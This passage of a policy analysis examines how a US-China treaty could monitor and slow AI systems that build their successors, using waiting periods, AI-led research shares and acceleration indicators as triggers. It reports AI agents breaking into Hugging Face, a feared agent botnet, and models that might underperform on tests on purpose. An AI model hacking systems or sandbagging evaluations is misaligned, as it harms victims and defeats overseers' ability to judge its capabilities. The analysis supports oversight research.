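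The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but even the longest is barely half of Finke's five years. The underlying problem is growth in computing power, which an agreement can limit. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap chip production, and a hardwired pause would stop production of the chips most useful for cheating.

### Duties from the first day

A conditional agreement can postpone its limits on training, but some monitoring has to start before the trigger. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days to register and consolidate chips, and wider checks on location and use could take about a year. If work on a one-year monitoring system began only at the trigger, and the length of tasks AI systems can handle kept doubling every four months, that length would grow eightfold before anyone could properly check compliance.

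A late start would also leave inspectors without a reliable baseline. If they start counting a state's chips only after the trigger, they can't easily tell whether it has hidden 20,000 that it bought two years earlier. A state that expects limits has a strong incentive to hide some in advance. Inspectors need production and sales records from the years before the limits apply, and practice interpreting their measurements.

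So from the first day, the agreement would have to require at least a chip register, reports on new production, protection for whistleblowers and joint trials of inspection methods. States might also have to allow some testing of their most advanced models, since chip records alone can't show that a capability threshold is near. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that also begins with transparency and confidence-building, so the two designs could look much the same in the early years.

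These duties make the conditional design less appealing to sceptics. In the earlier example of states A and B, a monitoring cost of 5 units was enough to keep B from signing. Governments can reduce the added cost by using systems they want anyway. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that tools for enforcing export controls could also help monitor an AI agreement. But the United States wants those tools mainly to see where its chips go abroad. China would need equivalent evidence about chips inside the United States, which American export controls don't provide.

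## The 2026 proposals to limit AI that builds its successors

A long pause enforced through hardware could fail because algorithms keep improving, and AI systems increasingly help researchers improve them. If that help becomes good enough, each system speeds up work on the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system designs and trains a more capable successor with no human involvement. Developers and their critics discussed this capability threshold more than any other in 2026. Once AI systems cross it, they might also reach a treaty's separate triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control within months of each other.

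Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Governments therefore still have time to make this capability a trigger before anyone reaches it, if they can agree on how to recognise it.

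### From an option to pause to a speed limit

The first proposals of 2026 asked only for the ability to slow AI development. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which called for a verifiable option to slow or pause development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes it as a significant report on the pace of the AI race. The same month, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for compulsory tests of several risks, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

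By September Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

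Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level just below a full pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on SALT, the American–Soviet talks of the 1970s that capped nuclear missiles.

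Amodei also suggested checkpoints, a form of if-then commitment. Once a model reached a defined capability threshold, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific and sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and regulate the overall pace of frontier development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the last two principles in more detail. For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors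 to help develop the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend this period. An agency would also set capability thresholds, and regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds.

He wrote these principles for American law, and he still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. The waiting period could nevertheless work as a treaty clause. It would be in force from the start but would restrict developers only when they finished a new model, and neither country would have to stop developing AI.

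### How a waiting period would slow the loop

Suppose a newly trained model needs 180 days to build its successor, and each later model needs half as long as the one before. The table includes a waiting period before each model may start building its successor.

| Wait for each new model | Time until the sixth successor | Time spent on the sixth successor alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | 6 days |
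| 14 days | 438 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 714 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 894 days | 96 days |

The wait makes little difference to the first successor, which takes 270 days instead of 180 under the longest rule. It matters far more later, when a new generation would otherwise appear every few days and nobody could test one model before the next replaced it. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when AI is improving fastest, without anyone having to measure the rate of improvement.

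These figures overstate the delay, because a developer can keep using its previous model while the new one waits. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If each had needed to wait 90 days, Anthropic's researchers would have kept working with a model one or two generations old.

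Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He had compared the September plan to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to about 50 when they needed to stop. After reading the new essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add 84 days in total.

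Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that developers can use a short delay well, but not that they would finish the harder research on controlling more capable systems in the same time.

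A treaty would have to define which models must wait. If the rule covered gains of 10% or more on an agreed index, a developer could make two gains of 9%, for a total of almost 19%, without triggering the rule. Drafters could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. They would also need to define when training ends, since a developer could keep training a model while that model worked on its successor.

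The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A model that finds faults in the software for monitoring training runs is doing safety work, but it may also make those runs more reliable and so speed up development of the next model. Inspectors would have to judge individual tasks, and competent inspectors could disagree about many of them.

The New Indian Express argues that the comparison with SALT fails because satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The newspaper notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A waiting period is somewhat easier to verify than a rate, since inspectors need only the date training ended and records of what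 the model did next. But the company holds both, so the rule depends on evaluators embedded there.

Even domestic evaluators may not see enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says that neither has given them full employee-like access because both companies have intellectual property to protect. Chinese inspectors in San Francisco and American inspectors in China would presumably see less.

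If only one side waits, its lead shrinks. If American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, two 90-day waits that China did not match could shorten that lead by up to six months.

### The share of research that AI leads

A treaty could also trigger wider restrictions when an indicator shows that self-improvement is under way. One possible indicator is the share of a company's research that AI leads. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

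The share of work that AI leads is easy to understand, but it depends on how the company divides and weighs its work. Suppose a company has 80 tasks that take one hour each and 20 that take 40 hours each, and AI leads all of the short ones. AI then leads 80% of the tasks but only 9% of the hours. A company that wanted to avoid a trigger at 50% could count hours instead of tasks, or name a human leader for projects that AI directs.

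A high share of work done by AI also need not mean faster progress. If AI takes over routine tasks while people still do the part that limits the pace, the share can rise a lot but the company may hardly speed up. A review of Anthropic by the nonprofit METR suggests that this was partly true in 2026. METR's researchers learned that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, though they saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

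This share of the research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so treaty parties that met twice a year could have found it near zero at one meeting and at about a quarter at the next. It therefore seems better suited to triggering close inspection than a halt.

### A doubling of the pace of progress

The pace of progress is a more direct indicator. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of earlier progress into one, and in November METR published evidence on how close the company was to reaching it.

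METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to staff, training and compute data, and results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their broader estimate, for well-defined tasks, was about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

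METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considered that figure very uncertain. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on that share. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, short of a doubling. At the upper end of the interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times.

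People who know the evidence well already disagree. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Under that policy, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Under a treaty, two governments could have the same disagreement, and the one with the faster developer would have reason to prefer the lower estimate.

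The result also depends on the baseline, which is the pace of progress between 2023 and 2025. METR warned that this pace may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR used, the index shows an acceleration of about 1.6 times instead of 1.9. The index may exaggerate real improvement too, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Estimates of the acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. An Anthropic safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because its data included newer models that Anthropic had not released. On the public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. A government that watched only public releases could therefore have missed the trigger.

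Self-reports would be worse. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's review is the closest thing so far to an outside determination, but it is not an independent measurement. It used Anthropic's index and data, and the company had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, and it would apply even more strongly to a report for a rival government.

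A rule that requires a sustained doubling in the pace of progress has the same delay as OpenAI's marker for self-improvement. If the pace had to stay doubled for a year, developers would make about two years of ordinary progress before the restrictions started.

### A successor built without people

Full recursive self-improvement is the clearest of the candidate triggers. If no person contributes, nobody has to estimate AI's share of the work or a baseline. But a developer could avoid the trigger by having one engineer approve each stage, even if the engineer understood little of what the system was doing. To prevent this, a treaty would have to require that people can follow and change the work, and somebody would have to judge how well they understood it.

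This trigger also comes very late, because inspectors can confirm that a model has built its successor only after the successor exists. In the example above, that successor may need only half as long to build another. Parties could therefore forbid full self-improvement and use earlier evidence to trigger other duties. For example, they could test whether a model in a closed facility can, without help, design and train a small system that outperforms a reference system. This would resemble the compulsory testing of automated research that Amodei proposed in June. Parties would have to agree on how much computing power and time to allow, and the test might underestimate a model that performed badly on purpose. Success on a small system also might not carry over to a large one, where a single experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

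### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The two governments have so far agreed to talks, notification and some principles on the military use of AI. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill recounts in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. The dialogue that Berkowitz reported in September 2026 came with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two leaders later reached an oral understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, in line with VOA's report of an agreement on human control. An oral understanding has no text to interpret, no inspectors and no procedure for handling a suspected breach.

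None of these steps restricts AI development. A notification threshold requires a government to tell the other side that something has happened, whereas a development threshold requires it to stop or change what its companies are doing. Notification can be justified with less proof. In the earlier example, an unnecessary restriction did 100 units of harm and a missed danger did 900, so a state would act once the chance of danger passed 10%. Suppose an unnecessary notification does only 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrecy, and failing to give a necessary one does 99. Notifying is then worthwhile once the chance passes 1%. Governments can agree on a low notification threshold because false alarms do little harm.

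An incident channel would also miss much of the danger from recursive self-improvement. A government can report a break-in by AI agents at another company, which has a victim, but it would have no incident to report if a company's model quietly built a better successor without any accident.

The parties could extend the channel to capabilities, with each government telling the other when a domestic model passes an agreed test of automated research, or when a company first lets a new model work on its successors. They would gain experience in making these judgments while no restrictions depended on the result. But a notice would also warn the rival that it had fallen behind, which might make it speed up, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests.

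Several groups want the talks to go in this direction. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and consider sharing research. The Institute for Progress recommends that they jointly write guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. Incident reports could supply some of the warning signs, but the brakes would require inspections that neither government has accepted.

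### Why both governments resist slowing down

President Trump's main reason for opposing limits is competition with China. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that, after Amodei's September essay, Trump said the United States leads China and he wants to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called the fear of AI a "hoax". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to the New Indian Express. Someone who believes this will see even a short delay as a serious loss if China doesn't also delay.

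The evidence on the Chinese side is less direct, since it comes from a state newspaper's commentary rather than a government negotiating position. According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), Global Times called Amodei's September essay a Cold War manual intended to contain China's AI industry through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. The complaint has some basis in the text. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei asks democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to deny China advanced chips. The Chinese government could therefore see a speed limit combined with export controls as a proposal that China slow down and remain behind.

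In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to reach a mutual agreement. China can make threats too, since it supplies rare earths for American weapons and many components for American data centres.

The New Indian Express uses a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute to explain the disagreement. In the model, two countries race, and the result depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure they are that the prize exists. In some conditions both pause, and in others both keep racing. They may also both want to pause but fear that the other will continue, or the leader may pause and the laggard use the chance to overtake.

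Inspections can help two countries that would both pause if they could be sure of each other. They don't help when a laggard wants to overtake, because proof that the leader has stopped makes racing more attractive. In the newspaper's view, Amodei assumes the second situation and tries to manage it with export controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. If that is right, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing may do more for a treaty than tighter controls would, although controls could still gain time if the talks failed. Statements that the winner takes everything make an agreement less likely, because a larger prize narrows the conditions in which one makes sense for both countries.

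### Regulators and incumbents

Some critics worry more about the regulators than about the race to develop AI. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei for writing at length about making AI reliable without discussing the officials who would control its kill switch. Le Pogam also argued that regulation suited to companies with large legal teams would let today's leading companies write the rules and keep others out.

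The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually come to control the regulation written for them. His argument may partly answer Trump's question in September about which industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, because leaders might seek rules that cost their future competitors more than themselves.

Amodei's proposal partly protects against this. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up would face none of these duties at first. The law would also leave companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness, and let states impose stricter rules. But a smaller company that caught up with the leaders would have to meet all the requirements at once, just when it became a serious competitor. And if an agency measured the frontier by the leaders' unreleased models, only they and the agency would know where the frontier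 was.

thezvi has nearly the opposite worry, that the rules would be too weak. He supports independent audits but doubts that anybody could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and he asks how failed tests would lead to consequences. Amodei would let regulators block releases, training runs and internal use, which would be a real consequence. The regulators would still need the staff and the political support to use that power against some of the country's most valuable companies.

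Competition makes a voluntary slowdown fragile in the meantime. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, while Anthropic held back its own. Amodei says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

Le Pogam's worry about officials would be more serious under a treaty. Amodei's plan would let an agency extend the 60-to-90-day wait, and a Chinese or American official on an international body would have an obvious reason to prolong the other country's wait. If both countries had to agree to an extension, the developer's own government could block it even when the evidence of danger was strong. Drafters could let either side extend a wait once, for perhaps 30 days, and require both to agree to anything longer. This would limit the harm from a dishonest extension, but inspectors who found something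 alarming would have only about a month to convince the developer's government, which would have the most to lose.
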